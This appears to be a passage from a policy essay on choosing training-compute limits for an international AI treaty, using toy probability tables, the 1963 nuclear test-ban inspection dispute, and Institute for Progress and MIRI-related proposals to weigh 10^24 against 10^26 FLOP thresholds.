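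Confidentiality has already made one outside assessment harder to verify. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let outside researchers examine internal data and interview staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but did not want to hand others a roadmap.

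The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is less worried about disclosure. It argues that publishing general technical facts would change little because the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of them already, but it makes an exception for new breakthroughs. The argument seems right for a breakdown of past gains, but a fixed-budget contest would aim to produce new breakthroughs, so its organisers should publish the scores and show the recipes only to inspectors. Other developers could still learn from a score that the result is possible, which is a reason to start with the smallest budget.

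### A toy calculation

These studies would take years, and governments may have to choose a limit before the results are available. One way to think about the choice is to assign probabilities to what is still unknown. The following is a toy example, not an estimate.

The unknown here is the least compute with which today's methods could produce the system the limit is meant to prevent. It is defined for today's methods because better methods cannot change the minimum across all possible methods. If the unknown is 10^x, and x is equally likely to be anywhere from 23 to 30, a limit of 10^24 is too loose when x is between 23 and 24, which has a probability of 1/7 (14%). A limit of 10^26 is too loose with a probability of 3/7 (43%).

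Now let methods improve sixfold a year for two years. The same capability takes 36 times less compute, which lowers x by log10(36), or about 1.56. The probabilities become

(1 + 1.56) / 7 = 37% for 10^24

(3 + 1.56) / 7 = 65% for 10^26

Each further year at that rate adds 11 percentage points. The two-year figures are 28% and 56% with threefold yearly progress, and 51% and 80% with Scher's twentyfold.

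The starting assumption matters at least as much.

| Assumption about x | 10^24 today | 10^24 after two years | 10^26 today | 10^26 after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 23 to 30 | 14% | 37% | 43% | 65% |
| Evenly spread from 20 to 30 | 40% | 56% | 60% | 76% |
| Evenly spread from 25 to 35 | 0% | 6% | 10% | 26% |
| Evenly spread from 26 to 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| Bell curve centred on 27, standard deviation 2 | 7% | 24% | 31% | 61% |

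The fourth assumption suits someone who thinks developers have tried today's methods so thoroughly that 10^26 FLOP cannot be enough with any combination of them. The first treats all those training runs as if they had revealed nothing. The truth is presumably somewhere between, and the research would help locate it. Suppose the contest teams had a 50% chance of finding a method that works with 10^24 FLOP, if one exists. If they all failed, the first assumption's 14% would fall to

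(1/7 × 0.5) / (1/7 × 0.5 + 6/7) = 8%

If their chance of finding it had been only 10%, the figure would barely move, to 13%.

A limit that is too loose does not by itself cause a disaster. Someone also has to find the method, and the system has to do terrible harm. Call those probabilities q and h. Under the first assumption, tightening the limit from 10^26 to 10^24 removes 2/7 of the probability that the limit is too loose, so it is worth doing if

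cost of the tighter limit < 2/7 × q × h × cost of the disaster

Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone might set both q and h near 1, which would make the tighter limit worth up to 29% of the value they put on avoiding extinction. Someone who assumes that x lies between 25 and 35, and sets q at 10% and h at 1%, gets 0.01%, nearly 3,000 times less. Counting FLOP would not settle the value of h. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task.

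### Three inspections or seven

Governments have negotiated over a number like this before. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, according to War on the Rocks.

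Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 suspicious tremors happened each year, ten of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would find at least one test 27% of the time, and seven would find one 53% of the time. A seismologist could improve these estimates, but whether 53% was good enough depended on how much cheating each government would tolerate and how much spying it feared from the inspectors. The article concludes that both numbers of inspections were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept.

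The two sides never agreed on a number, and they also disagreed about inspection procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only ones that required intrusive inspections. Negotiators on AI might make a similar bargain by limiting the huge training runs that are easy to detect and leaving small ones unrestricted.

Choosing between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP requires the same kind of judgment as negotiating the 1963 nuclear test ban, but with weaker evidence. The negotiators knew what a nuclear test was, and an inspection could have shown whether one had taken place. Even if inspectors verified every training run perfectly, governments could not be sure that runs below the limit were too small to produce the systems it was meant to prevent. When treaty members choose a limit, they therefore also choose how much of that uncertainty to accept, and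 it would be more honest to state the accepted probability next to the limit.

### Whether to act before the research is done

The strongest reason for a strict limit now is that governments can raise a limit that turns out to be too low, but they may be unable to contain a superintelligence that someone has already trained. Scher and colleagues add that waiting makes a treaty harder to enforce, because chips spread to more places and AI may begin to speed up its own development. They also point out that the nuclear industry guards against accidents hundreds of times less likely than the 10% chance of extinction that many experts give.

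They acknowledge that the agreement would forgo useful AI, end the United States' lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian control.

Opponents of limits can fairly say that these costs are nearly certain, while the danger is not. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work at or with the Institute for Progress, are not sure that the benefits of slowing AI down outweigh the harm, especially if governments do it badly. The institute's report notes that faster progress could bring economic growth and cures for diseases, and that Epoch AI's tests up to August 2026 showed no recent acceleration in capabilities.

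This is a good argument against pursuing safety no matter what is sacrificed, but it does not show that a loose limit is safe. Showing that would require the same lower bound that MIRI lacks. Anyone who opposes a strict limit is also relying on an unknown, and should say which row of the table they think is correct.

A limit could be higher than MIRI's. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of a group of researchers, proposes that factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. People would keep the AI they have. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the compute needed for training would fall by a factor of 60 million in a decade, so the pause could hardly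 last that long unless progress slowed a great deal. A study that separated the sources of progress would help show whether such a slowdown is likely.

The Institute for Progress proposes preparing limits before deciding whether to use them. Its proposal responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The institute wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, to write guidelines with the companies. The guidelines would include thresholds for when AI that does AI research becomes too risky, requirements for how closely people must supervise it, and plans for what happens if a company crosses a threshold. The government would then consider steering researchers and chips away from the riskiest work and towards safety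 research, defences against misuse, and wider use of existing AI.

Under this proposal, the thresholds would concern what AI does inside a company, so nobody would have to guess how much compute AGI requires. The preparations are useful even if the danger never comes. They include at least $84 million a year for CAISI, a data centre where outsiders can verify how the chips are used, and joint guidelines with China. The fixed-budget trials alone might cost more than CAISI's proposed minimum budget, but that is still little compared with the harm from a badly chosen limit.

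The plan's weakness is that it could leave governments too little time to act. The institute itself says that acceleration could be quick and come with little warning, and it cites leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic who expect full automation of AI research by 2028. METR's simpler forecast puts 99% automation at 2032. If the company leaders are right and a treaty takes one or two years to come into force, as MIRI assumes, governments that began negotiating only after a company crossed a threshold would probably be too late. The plan also calls only for "consideration" of a response once a threshold is crossed, and the company could carry on in the meantime.

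Preparation is still the better first step for governments that cannot yet agree on a strict limit, as long as they negotiate the response along with the thresholds. They could agree now on how to count FLOP, start the cheaper studies, and write a compute limit that takes effect automatically if AI reaches a stated level of research ability. They should recalculate that limit every year, because two years of sixfold annual progress would make an unchanged limit 36 times looser before it took effect.
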